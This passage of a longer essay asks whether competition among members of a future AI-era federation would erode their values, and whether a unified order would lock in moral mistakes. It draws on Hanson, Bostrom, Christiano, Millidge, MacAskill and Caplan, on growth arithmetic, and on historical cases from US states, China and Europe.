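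He is somewhat more hopeful about AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that people who would never let markets reshape human family life might let them reshape AI cultures. Market competition might then select strongly enough to end cultural drift. He says this would fail if people became fond enough of AIs to shield them from competition, or afraid enough to force them to keep human values. Because the remedy works only if AI cultures are free to abandon human values, it is an odd one for anyone who wants to preserve those values.

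### Is a maladaptive value a bad one?

The easiest part of Hanson's argument to doubt is his forecast that innovation will collapse. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Hanson's interviewer wrote after the interview, accepts that modern culture is badly maladapted but doesn't accept this forecast. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people means fewer new ideas, and Charles Jones, who built one of the best known, says that its results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think universities and research institutions have made innovation depend much less on population size. Boyd would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but not about one with somewhat fewer than ten billion. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. But Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people,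 and the birth rate would hardly matter to a civilization already run by AI.

Nobody has measured the loss of variety. When the interviewer asked for an index, Hanson said the difficulty was deciding how much weight to give each kind of difference. He dismisses differences in food, clothing and favourite films as shallow, and counts only those that affect which cultures grow or shrink. This choice is defensible, but it makes the claim of a vast reduction in variety depend on judgments about which differences matter.

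A deeper objection is that cultures can correct mistakes without selection. Britain abolished its slave trade without first losing a war to a more humane country. If cultures can notice and fix their own errors, having few rivals is less dangerous than Hanson supposes. His argument still applies to errors that nobody notices, or that people notice but are too attached to give up.

*Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks from whose point of view any of this is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies because they have more children, selection is working as it should, and that what Hanson says he would miss, such as open inquiry, is just what his own culture happens to value. Hanson answered in the comments that this was his point, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christians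 from replacing it. He added that the fall of a global culture would probably do damage almost everywhere.

Hanson's answer makes his argument consistent, but it also exposes a tension that the interviewer had noticed. He wants to save certain values that selection would remove, yet he thinks our culture is failing because it holds on to such values. He proposes choosing the few things that matter most and combining them with whatever else a culture needs to survive. The interviewer suggests a more modest way to preserve the love of truth, which is to build monasteries, as people did in earlier dark ages.

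Much of the confusion comes from the word "maladaptive", which can describe a value that fails to spread or a value that leaves its holders with fewer descendants. Often only one of these is true of a value. A preference for small families can spread through a population because people copy their most admired neighbours, even though those who adopt it have fewer children. Among AI systems, the two could differ in new ways. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* pointed out that an AI might multiply because it makes money for its owner, which is little evidence that it is good for the culture around it.

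Value drift is different from both meanings. The Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy, which is a very maladaptive rule, and they have almost died out. But they kept to it for more than two centuries, and their founders would have approved. A movement that drops its founders' principles one by one to attract more members may be very well adapted even though its values have drifted a long way. Hanson is right that a value has to survive to guide anybody's decisions, but a civilization can thrive without having kept its values.

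## Does competition between members of a federation erode their values?

Some members of a federation could hold firmly to their founding values and still lose influence, though less severely than the Shakers did, if neighbours whose commitments took fewer resources grew faster. The civilization's decisions would change even if no member's values did, because those neighbours would own more and more of it. This is selection, in which a value becomes more common because its holders grow, win or persuade more than others. It is the main reason to doubt that a divided civilization could keep its values.

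### Bostrom's case for a single order

Nick Bostrom outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), which summarizes his paper on the future of human evolution. He offers it as a suggestive story rather than a proof. Human evolution seems to have stopped, he says, only because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the hardware. They could also predict which traits would succeed and adopt them in advance.

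Many of the things people value use up resources without bringing in more. Bostrom calls these "hobbies". Examples would include making music for its own sake and looking after someone who can never repay the help. An agent that spends some of its resources on hobbies has less to invest in growth than one that doesn't. Some pleasures do return at least as much as they use, and Bostrom presumes that play evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful. But he sees no guarantee that the activities that are useful in future will be ones we value now, or even that they will involve consciousness.

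The hobbyists' share of all resources might shrink while their own holdings kept growing, or they might lose what they have and die out. If somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly, Bostrom expects that only their share would shrink, but he thinks such enforcement would be hard across cosmic distances. Without it, he fears they would die out. Even a shrinking share could be a catastrophe if nearly everything ended up with types whose existence we had no reason to value.

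A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else. But the tax would slow the society's growth, so a neighbour without one would grow faster and eventually replace it. Bostrom concludes that the only solution may be a singleton, which could apply the tax everywhere. He warns that the process could be hard to halt once started.

Erosion follows only if no singleton forms and competition fails to reward what we value. Much of the later disagreement is about whether competition would reward it.

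### How quickly a small advantage takes over

Suppose that the holders of some value system start with a thousandth of a civilization's resources and grow 1 per cent faster per generation than everyone else. The ratio of their resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 999 and rises by a factor of 1.01 each generation. They own half of everything when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, which takes

n = ln(999) / ln(1.01) ≈ 690 generations

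| Advantage per generation | Generations to go from a thousandth to half | With 25-year generations | With one generation a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 69,000 | 1.7 million years | 190 years |
| 0.1% | About 6,900 | 170,000 years | 19 years |
| 1% | About 690 | 17,000 years | 1.9 years |
| 10% | About 72 | 1,800 years | 10 weeks |

The change is hard to see for most of that time. With a 1 per cent advantage, the faster growers still own less than 2 per cent after 300 generations and about 13 per cent after 500, but they own 99.9 per cent by generation 1,400. A civilization that waited until the change was obvious would have very little time to respond, particularly if its members could copy themselves daily.

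The calculation assumes that children keep their parents' values. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that has grown even though many people leave it, because the average Hutterite woman had nine children, according to research from 1985. Suppose half of every generation left and joined an outside population that exactly replaced itself. A group with that birth rate would pass 30 per cent of the total population within ten generations, but its share would level off at about 36 per cent because the people who left would keep adding to the outside population. So a value that spreads through fast population growth can stop gaining share if many of its holders abandon it.

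A group can also grow richer while its share falls. If the slower group grows by 2 per cent a generation and the faster one by about 3 per cent, the slower group will own more than 900,000 times its original holdings by the time its share has fallen to half. Members who wanted to live by their own values will have done very well, but those who wanted their values to guide the whole civilization will have lost half their say. Growth on that scale must eventually stop. Once nobody can find new resources, one group can gain only at another's expense, and protecting property matters much more.

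### A change that nobody chose

Competition has already transformed human life at least once without anyone deciding that it should. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to outnumber foragers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had been able to choose.

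Farming shows that a way of life can spread across most of the world by supporting more people, whether or not it makes them better off. We can't ask the foragers whether they would have rejected everything that came with farming, and bad nutrition alone doesn't show that they would have.

Competition between societies seems less harsh in modern history. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this makes them somewhat less competitive economically, but no rival has replaced them because of it. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. First, societies can afford some waste because average incomes are far above subsistence, but they will lose that surplus if growth eventually stops while populations keep rising. Second, technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to take over before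 circumstances change again, but selection can catch up if invention slows down.

Even if the surviving decision-makers later stop competing and choose their future deliberately, this might not undo the damage. Competition can change what they want, so they would be choosing with the values it gave them. The result could still be value drift, even if they were entirely satisfied with it.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

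The term "destructive competition" covers two quite different problems. In one, everybody loses. Suppose two members of a federation each spend 30 per cent of their income on weapons because the other does. If both cut this to 5 per cent, neither would be less safe, and each could spend another quarter of its income on whatever it values. Both would agree to the cut if they could trust each other to make it.

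Such an agreement may be very difficult to reach, but no member wants the waste, even if their values have nothing in common. A member devoted to religious contemplation and one devoted to making paperclips would both rather have more resources left over. Better ways of making and checking promises would make agreement easier.

In the other problem, one side's values give it an advantage and it doesn't want to stop competing. An agreement can't make everyone better off, because one side wants the outcome that the other regards as a disaster. Making everyone better at negotiating would therefore do little to help. How serious this problem is depends on whether good values put their holders at a disadvantage.

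### Can good values copy a rival's strategy?

The claim that competition doesn't erode values is known as the strategy-stealing assumption, after a 2019 essay of that name by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy, so they have no inherent disadvantage. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove that the second player in some symmetrical games has no winning strategy, because the first player could have used it first.

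Suppose a community that wants to create happy lives is competing with an AI that wants to create paperclips. Both need energy, computers and security, whatever they plan to do with them afterwards. The community can invest as much as the AI, defend itself in the same way and bargain just as hard. The two would act identically until the competition was over, and only then would they start making happy lives or paperclips.

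Human values could remain fully competitive even in an economy where human labour was worthless. AI systems far more capable than any human could do the work, guided by human values, much as a retired person can live on investments that somebody else manages.

On this view, hobbies put a group at a disadvantage only if it insists on enjoying them straight away. If two groups start with equal resources, and one spends 1 per cent of its resources on hobbies every generation while the other spends nothing, the first will have less than a thousandth of the second's resources after 694 generations. A patient group would also spend nothing, keep pace with its rival, and end up with more than a thousand times as much to devote to its values as the group that spent along the way. Success would then no longer depend on what an agent ultimately wants. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012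 and says Christiano elaborated it the next year.

However, a patient group has to live for hundreds of generations without the things it cares about, and Assadi doubts that people would necessarily be willing to give up so much for such distant benefits. The plan also works only if the competition eventually ends. A group that always has a rival will always have a reason to postpone, and if it postpones forever, it will behave exactly like a group that never had any other aims.

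Some values are about how to act rather than what to achieve, so a member can't postpone them. If a member refuses to lie or to use workers who suffer, and the winning strategy involves doing so, it must either fall behind or abandon the value. A member that has to keep fragile biological humans alive is also at a disadvantage, because rivals could threaten those humans and the member can't copy the strategy of having no such dependants. Some members may have an advantage in persuasion if their views are easier to spread, regardless of merit. A reckless member may also gain ground by carrying out plans that it would reject if it thought about them.

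This argument is particularly relevant to value drift because preserving values itself uses resources. Before a careful member upgrades its AI systems or sends copies of them elsewhere, it has to check that the new ones share its values. A member that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checks. If checking uses 1 per cent of a member's resources each generation, then, as in the hobbies example, careless members grow from a thousandth of the total to half in about 690 generations.

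The disadvantage may be much smaller than that if, as Finnveden suggested, a civilization needs to protect only a few crucial files. If the whole effort set a member back by 0.001 per cent per generation, the same takeover would take about 690,000 generations. Carelessness also has risks, because a careless member's successors may quarrel with it or with each other, as colonies have often done with the countries that founded them. Competition may therefore favour an intermediate amount of care, enough to prevent damaging rebellions but less than a member devoted to its founding values would want. Storage takes few resources, so the largest disadvantage will probably be the delay while a member tests a new kind of mind that its rivals are already using.

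### Locusts

The strategy-stealing assumption fails most clearly when some agents want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Futurists sometimes call these agents "locusts". Because a locust isn't saving its resources for anything else, it would burn nearly all of them whenever doing so let it reach new resources slightly sooner, and a race to settle space might offer it many such chances. A group that wanted to build something with its resources couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for.

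Negotiating with locusts doesn't work, because a truce would take away the growth and consumption they want. A paperclip maker at least has a reason to accept one, since less waste leaves more metal for paperclips. If a locust also likes building weapons, it will keep building them after everybody else has offered to disarm. Showing restraint in the hope that a locust will do the same only leaves it more to consume.

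The other members could forbid anyone from creating locusts, or contain them while they are still small. Both require somebody to watch what kinds of minds people make and step in early, and an authority with that much power could misuse it.

However, the locust is an example chosen to break the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption fails if even one possible value system has an advantage, but such a system does no harm unless someone creates it or it evolves. Most members would have no reason to design a locust, and all would have grounds to object to one.

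Selection could still move a civilization part of the way there without anybody intending it. People who start by wanting money for some purpose sometimes end up wanting it for its own sake, and organizations founded to do some good can come to care mainly about their size. Each such change frees resources for growth, which gives those who change a small advantage. A federation is more likely to face members that have become a little more like locusts than their founders were, and a law that identified those members would be hard to write.

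It is also unclear how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be highly intelligent to outcompete other intelligent agents, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, their world would contain a great many conscious beings, who might or might not enjoy their lives. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out either a world with no experience at all or one with a great deal of suffering.

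### Millidge's defence of competition

According to the arguments for erosion, most of what people value is a disadvantage that competition would remove. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that competition produced those values.

Millidge starts with plankton. The ocean contains a huge variety of them, even though they compete fiercely for much the same sunlight in much the same water. One species doesn't replace all the others because organisms have limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each new species also creates openings for others. When a species becomes very successful, every other species benefits more from evolving ways to counter it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's advantage depends on how common it is.

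The takeover calculation assumed that the advantage stays the same at every size. If a 1 per cent advantage instead shrinks steadily as its holders multiply, and disappears when they own a fifth of everything, their share will stop growing at a fifth. Nobody knows whether the advantages of AI systems would shrink in this way. An AI that can buy more hardware and run copies of itself on it may not face the limits that plankton do.

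Millidge traces human values to the advantages of cooperation. People who band together beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger and envy, which lead people to punish cheats. Societies later built these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and honour. Millidge treats liberalism as another technology for cooperation, since it lets people who disagree about religion and politics work together, and says that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On this view, the values of a civilization sheltered from competition would also drift, at random and mostly towards things nobody wants.

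Cooperation doesn't evolve everywhere, and Millidge sets out the conditions it needs and asks whether AI systems would meet them.

| Condition | Why cooperation depends on it | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can punish any one cheat | One system might pull far ahead of the others |
| Something to gain from each other | Working together has to pay | Systems with a single fixed goal may have little to trade |
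| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Systems could live indefinitely and remember every deal |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate and coordinate | Systems could send each other their internal states directly |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist in order to discourage it | Systems that can read each other's minds may not need those values |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on general rules such as "do not steal" | Systems might calculate afresh each time whether stealing pays |

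In a standard game theory model of repeated dealings, two agents each get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is a probability *w* that they will meet again, and an agent that has been cheated never cooperates with that partner again. Cooperating throughout yields 3/(1 − *w*) on average, while cheating from the first round yields 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least one half.

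This result depends on the victim being able to retaliate. If one agent is so strong that its partner has to keep cooperating whatever happens, the strong agent gets 5 every round by cheating, and honesty is never the better strategy, however many times they will meet again. Equal power therefore matters more than the other conditions, and Millidge agrees that a singleton would have nothing to keep it in check. Millidge adds that being stronger than any other agent is far from being stronger than all of them combined, and that coalitions can restrain an agent that is only stronger than each of them individually.

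AI systems might cooperate far better than people do. Empires could grow much larger if copies of the ruler replaced disloyal generals and officials. Millidge thinks that minds might therefore merge into much larger ones, and could eventually form a singleton. This singleton would have had to attract its members, so Millidge expects its values to be a compromise that many kinds of mind could accept. That is more encouraging than a singleton with arbitrary values, but it would still end the federation.

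### Cooperation among whom?

Several commenters on the published talk accepted that AI systems would probably cooperate, but asked why this should benefit humans. One compared AI systems to corporations, arguing that corporations' ability to have reputations and make agreements is useful, but that nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake and a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another observed that human kindness evolved among people of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other animals is not an encouraging precedent.

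A further objection is that competition among capable AI systems might produce only friendliness that lasts while it is useful, because a system that can work out when to cooperate has no need to care about its partners. Some people are also friendly because it usually benefits them, and they look the same as people who value friendship in itself until the benefit ends and they leave. The same commenter argued that this wouldn't require enormous computing power, because even quite ordinary minds drop a habit as soon as it stops being useful.

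Millidge agreed in reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and claimed only that it can, and did in humans. Cooperation may be a common outcome, but it need not involve humans or lead to values we would recognize as good.

Even if Millidge were right about everything, the argument would show only that competition tends to produce decent values of a certain type, whatever the members started with, and not that a federation could keep its values. A member founded on celibacy, or on care for creatures that can offer nothing in return, might slowly turn into a reliable trading partner with a good reputation and no trace of its founding purpose. This would probably still be value drift, even if outsiders thought it an improvement.

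The talk is more useful for identifying which values are in danger. Honesty towards equals, keeping promises and punishing cheats are likely to survive in any federation whose members stay roughly equal and keep dealing with each other. The values most at risk are those that benefit beings who can't reward or punish anyone, such as concern for animals, the weak or people not yet born.

### Three ways to stop the competition

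Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent competition from steering the future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let independent actors agree to avoid such practices. A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its rivals, because falling behind would no longer put it in danger. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farming peoples couldn't easily reach them. Distances in space might one day protect people in the same way.

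If competition takes over whenever all three conditions are missing, the probability that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put these at 80, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 24 per cent chance of a future shaped by competition, assuming that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. To get below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, they would have to be about 79 per cent sure, at each step, that the condition will not hold. Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers, and uses the formula only to show that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence.

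Each condition makes it possible to avoid such a future but doesn't guarantee it. A world government might not use its power this way, or might not last, and it would also face internal competition. Millidge expects that a very large mind made of many smaller ones would have to guard against something like cancer, in which some parts start reproducing for their own benefit. A unified civilization has to police selection among its own departments and AI systems, though it has no outside rivals to hurry it.

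Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, risked overfishing. They agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved along by one every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good places. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, governments with no common ruler agreed to limit CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer.

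Both examples were easier problems than the one facing an AI civilization. The fishers all wanted fish to remain the following year, and no country valued damage to the ozone layer for its own sake. Everyone wanted these races to stop, but a federation might also have to restrain a member that likes the results of a race.

Separate powers also have trouble keeping the bargains they make. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger country 60 per cent of what they are disputing. But this would make it stronger still, and nothing would stop it from returning with new demands, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because these systems may find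 each other's inner workings as hard to read as we find brains, and future technology may help deception as much as openness.

### What a federation would have to limit

A federation with the right shared rules meets Assadi's condition of strong coordination, because its members have agreed to limits and have some way to enforce them. If its common institutions could use force against any member, Assadi might instead call it a world government, though he admits that the boundary is unclear. The United States under the Articles of Confederation is a borderline case. The label doesn't matter here, because either condition is enough.

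Bostrom's argument therefore supports full unification less than it first seems to. It shows that some authority must be able to stop any member from gaining by abandoning what the others want to protect, but not that this authority needs the final say on religion, education or family life. The federation would have to act as one on growth, but its members could go on deciding most other matters for themselves.

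The limits have to cover the kind of competition that causes the erosion. A shared floor that only forbade war would protect slow-growing members from conquest, but a faster member could still buy up most of the resources peacefully. To prevent that, the federation would need something like Bostrom's tax. Taking just under 1 per cent of a fast-growing member's holdings each generation would cancel out a 1 per cent advantage in growth. Persuasion is harder to limit. If one member's values spread because they are catchy, a ban on spreading them would also stop members from learning from each other, which would block endorsed change as well as drift.

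The argument that competition erodes values applies most strongly to separate powers, which have no common rules to restrain a faster-growing neighbour. It applies nearly as strongly to a confederation that members can leave, because the member with the most to gain from unrestricted growth has the most reason to leave. A federation is vulnerable to the extent that its limits on members have gaps or it has outside rivals. A rule that slows every member down is dangerous if an outside power doesn't follow it, and a unified civilization would face the same danger if it ever met aliens.

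A federation also has to restrain a faster-growing member in time. Suppose ten members start out equal and one finds a way to grow 1 per cent faster than the rest. After about 126 generations it owns 28 per cent of the total and the others own 8 per cent each. Hale would call a region of an ethnic federation dominant at that 20-point gap, if resources count as population does. The other nine can still outweigh it if they act together. After about 220 generations it owns as much as all of them combined, and from then on any limit on its growth will probably need its consent.

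## Does a unified civilization lock in its moral mistakes?

An authority strong enough to stop competition from eroding a civilization's values would also be strong enough to stop anyone from correcting them. This is the usual case against a unified civilization, and it has four steps:

1. The values people hold today probably contain serious errors.
2. People find such errors by listening to dissenters, comparing their society with others and trying out alternatives.
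3. A single order weakens dissent, comparison and trial.
4. A single order's errors will therefore last longer than those of a divided civilization.

Present values almost certainly contain errors. Most past societies accepted at least one practice that nearly everyone now condemns, such as slavery or burning heretics, and few of their members were troubled by it. We would have to be very lucky to be the first to get everything right. The philosopher Evan Williams pointed out in 2015 that there are also many ways to go wrong. If we face twenty unrelated moral questions and have a 90 per cent chance of being right about each, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

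Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can still accept the argument by defining an error as a value that its holders would give up after informed reflection. Correcting an error is then endorsed change.

The history of abolition fits the claim about how people find errors, since John Newton turned against the slave trade only after others had begun to challenge it. The argument's claim about a single order is disputed.

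### What a single order would lose

Rivals have often forced countries to change. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill notes that a world government, or one country that dominated all the others, would no longer face that pressure.

If the order were a dictatorship, its ruler could also avoid having to justify their views to critics, and moral progress often depends on that kind of open debate. MacAskill also expects global dictators to be worse than average people, because those who seek that much power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator might still reflect at length or give up power, but MacAskill thinks dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely and permanent rule more likely.

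A unified civilization could be a world republic rather than a dictatorship. With elections and a free press, it could keep open debate and lose only the pressure from outside, so the lock-in argument is much weaker in that case.

MacAskill also worries that moral progress might stop once people can design their successors. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, each generation could end it by making the next one agree with it. Members of a federation could do this too, though they probably wouldn't all pass on the same views.

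### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

Rulers can gain permanent control in stages, even if they lack the means for it when they take over. MacAskill imagines a new world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make themselves very likely to last another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

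Suppose that each term is twice as long as the one before, and that the rulers have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each term. Seventeen terms take them past a million years:

10 + 20 + 40 + … = 10 × (2¹⁷ − 1) ≈ 1.3 million years

Their chance of surviving all seventeen terms is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. If every term lasted only ten years, with the same 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, their chance of reaching even a thousand years would be 0.6 per cent.

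The difference arises because the yearly risk halves each term and must reach about one in 13 million by the seventeenth. Human empires' yearly risk of ending did not fall with age. An AI-run order might do better, but MacAskill's example shows only that early entrenchment could become permanent, not that it usually would.

The set of norms that rulers entrench could also grow. MacAskill suggests that a world might at first commit itself to only a few minimal moral norms, which then lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. This could happen to the minimum rules shared across a federation as easily as to the laws of a unified civilization.

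### The sight of a freer society

In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their systems didn't work, as many people in the West assume. In his view, these regimes were most secure when they performed worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and ruled until they died, while reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

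Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith probably mainly because they saw richer and happier countries, which senior officials were the most likely to have visited. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that those countries could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

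Several totalitarian states could also be stable if they were all equally miserable, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Caplan thinks the danger would come from new countries breaking away, because one might liberalize and make the others look bad. Separate societies therefore help expose a mistake only if at least one of them isn't making it.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than 5 per cent.

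Most of the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent follows from the definition, since a totalitarian world government requires a world government, so the gap is weaker evidence against unification than it looks. The 25 per cent figure is more informative, because it means that even Caplan, who regards world government as the most dangerous political development, thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it would not lead to lasting totalitarianism.

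The historical evidence is also thin. Caplan concedes that the Soviet bloc countries were so closely connected that their collapse basically counts as one case.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that if it later went wrong, there would be no free countries left to act as a safety valve. A commenter on Caplan's Econlib summary of his chapter on totalitarianism (2005) countered that would-be despots usually justify emergency powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government wouldn't have.

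### Do federations learn from their members' experiments?

US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try a social experiment without risk to the rest of the country. If the other states then copy what works, a federation can test its ideas without depending on anyone at the centre.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced how 602 policies spread among 48 states from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had. This pattern is consistent with states learning from their neighbours, but it could also arise because neighbours compete with each other and tend to have similar needs. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether states run by the same party have adopted the policy.

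Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is a good example. When it began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. Decades later the federal government offered to expand the programme and pay at least 90 per cent of the cost of covering the newly eligible. Democratic states mostly accepted quickly, while many Republican states delayed or refused, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

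Voters' opinions don't seem to explain the change. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for how similar voters' views were in different states, the effect of party control hardly shrank. They also found that, among policies economists had evaluated, party politics had come to matter more both for those that worked and for those that didn't. American states adopt new policies faster than they used to, but now seem to pay more attention to which other states have adopted a policy than to what it achieved.

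States can also learn from each other's failures. Craig Volden found that they were much more likely to abandon a policy if similar programmes had already failed elsewhere, as the UVA Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* reports. But this held only for states with highly professional legislatures. So learning from many experiments also requires people with the time and skill to study them.

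Moral reforms can spread in the same way. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, and 15 states had granted them full voting rights by the time Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1919. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), the campaigners often belonged to national organizations with close ties to their state branches. Similar networks have since spread "Stand Your Ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in self-defence. The Center also notes that competition can block labour and environmental rules, since a state that adopts them alone may lose business to its neighbours.

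Federal autonomy let Wyoming give women the vote half a century before the Nineteenth Amendment, but it also let the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden exclude women from its own votes until 1990.

### Experiments run from the centre

A unified order can run experiments too. China's central government has been trying out policies in selected places since the 1980s, and *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 of these trials from 19,812 government documents. About 46 per cent never became national policy, so the government does drop ideas it once thought promising, usually quietly, by not extending the trial.

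The trials gave the government a biased picture. In about 81 per cent of them, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' incentives, such as local politicians' hopes of promotion. Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more in the relevant policy area during a trial, and this extra spending did not recur when the policy went national.

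Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully correct for any of this. It was more likely to adopt a policy nationally if the test sites were richer, or if a test site had received an unexpected windfall from land sales during the trial, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Once a policy went national, places that resembled the test sites benefited most.

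By contrast, DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that American states with more resources were more likely to originate new policies. The American trials are probably more representative, but the states have become worse at using the results.

A central authority can also start to experiment less. The number of new trials in China each year peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute at least part of the decline to ministries that took direct control of their local offices and then ran fewer trials, which suggests that centralization can reduce experimentation without anyone intending it.

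The centre also chooses which questions to test. The four trials that Wang and Yang describe in detail concerned carbon trading, business licences, crop insurance and county finances. A government that picks its own experiments is unlikely to test whether it should be in charge.

### Unified China and fragmented Europe

Historians have long compared China, which a single empire ruled for much of the past two thousand years, with Europe, which nobody reunited after the fall of Rome. Walter Scheidel, quoted in Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, argues that Europe's divisions produced diversity, competition and innovation, and that its states were stable enough to preserve what worked.

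Division also protected dissenters. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2017) summary, Joel Mokyr argues that thinkers who were unwelcome in one European state could take their ideas to another. John Locke, for example, wrote his letter on religious toleration in Amsterdam while hiding from the English government.

China had invented printing, gunpowder and the compass, but by 1850 its income per head was only a fifth of Britain's, according to The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't*. How much of this gap was due to unity is hard to say, and critics have attacked the comparison from several directions:

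- Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Chinese living standards were roughly comparable to England's until about 1800, and that Britain then pulled ahead because of advantages specific to its situation. Understanding Society's *Beyond divergence* (2011) presents this as a challenge to the view that Europe had better institutions or ideas. If Pomeranz is right, China had been unified for many centuries without falling far behind.
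- Wong, another historian of China, warns against the trap of asking why China did not become Britain. Other parts of the world faced different problems and solved them with different knowledge.
- The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn’t China Give Birth to Democracy?* objects that China and early modern Europe are only two cases. A theory about systems of competing states has to work for the others in history too.

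Unity also had benefits. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, argue that unity gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more vulnerable to occasional disasters. They think China centralized because it faced a severe threat of invasion from one direction, while Europe faced several smaller threats. If so, geography and enemies shaped both the political structure and much of what followed, so the effect of structure alone is very hard to isolate.

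The comparison is also mostly about wealth and technology, which are poor measures of moral progress. The rival states that gave refuge to Locke's generation also competed to ship enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and each had reason to fear that the others would take over its share of the trade if it stopped.

Footbinding is a better test, because it was a moral mistake that lasted for centuries in a mostly unified country. The Qing emperors tried to ban it in the seventeenth century and gave up. Chinese reformers and foreign missionaries campaigned against it in the late nineteenth century, and in 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that foreigners ridiculed China for it. Within a few decades, the practice had collapsed in most of the country. This supports Caplan's claim that seeing other societies helps people notice their own mistakes. The failed Qing ban also shows that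 a central government can recognize a mistake and still be unable to stop it.

### Slavery under a federation and under a parliament

Federations preserve moral mistakes too, and American slavery is a clear example. The northern states passed abolition laws between 1780 and 1804. But the Constitution left slavery to each state, and even most of its opponents accepted that Congress had no power to abolish it in the South. The number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Slavery ended only after a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

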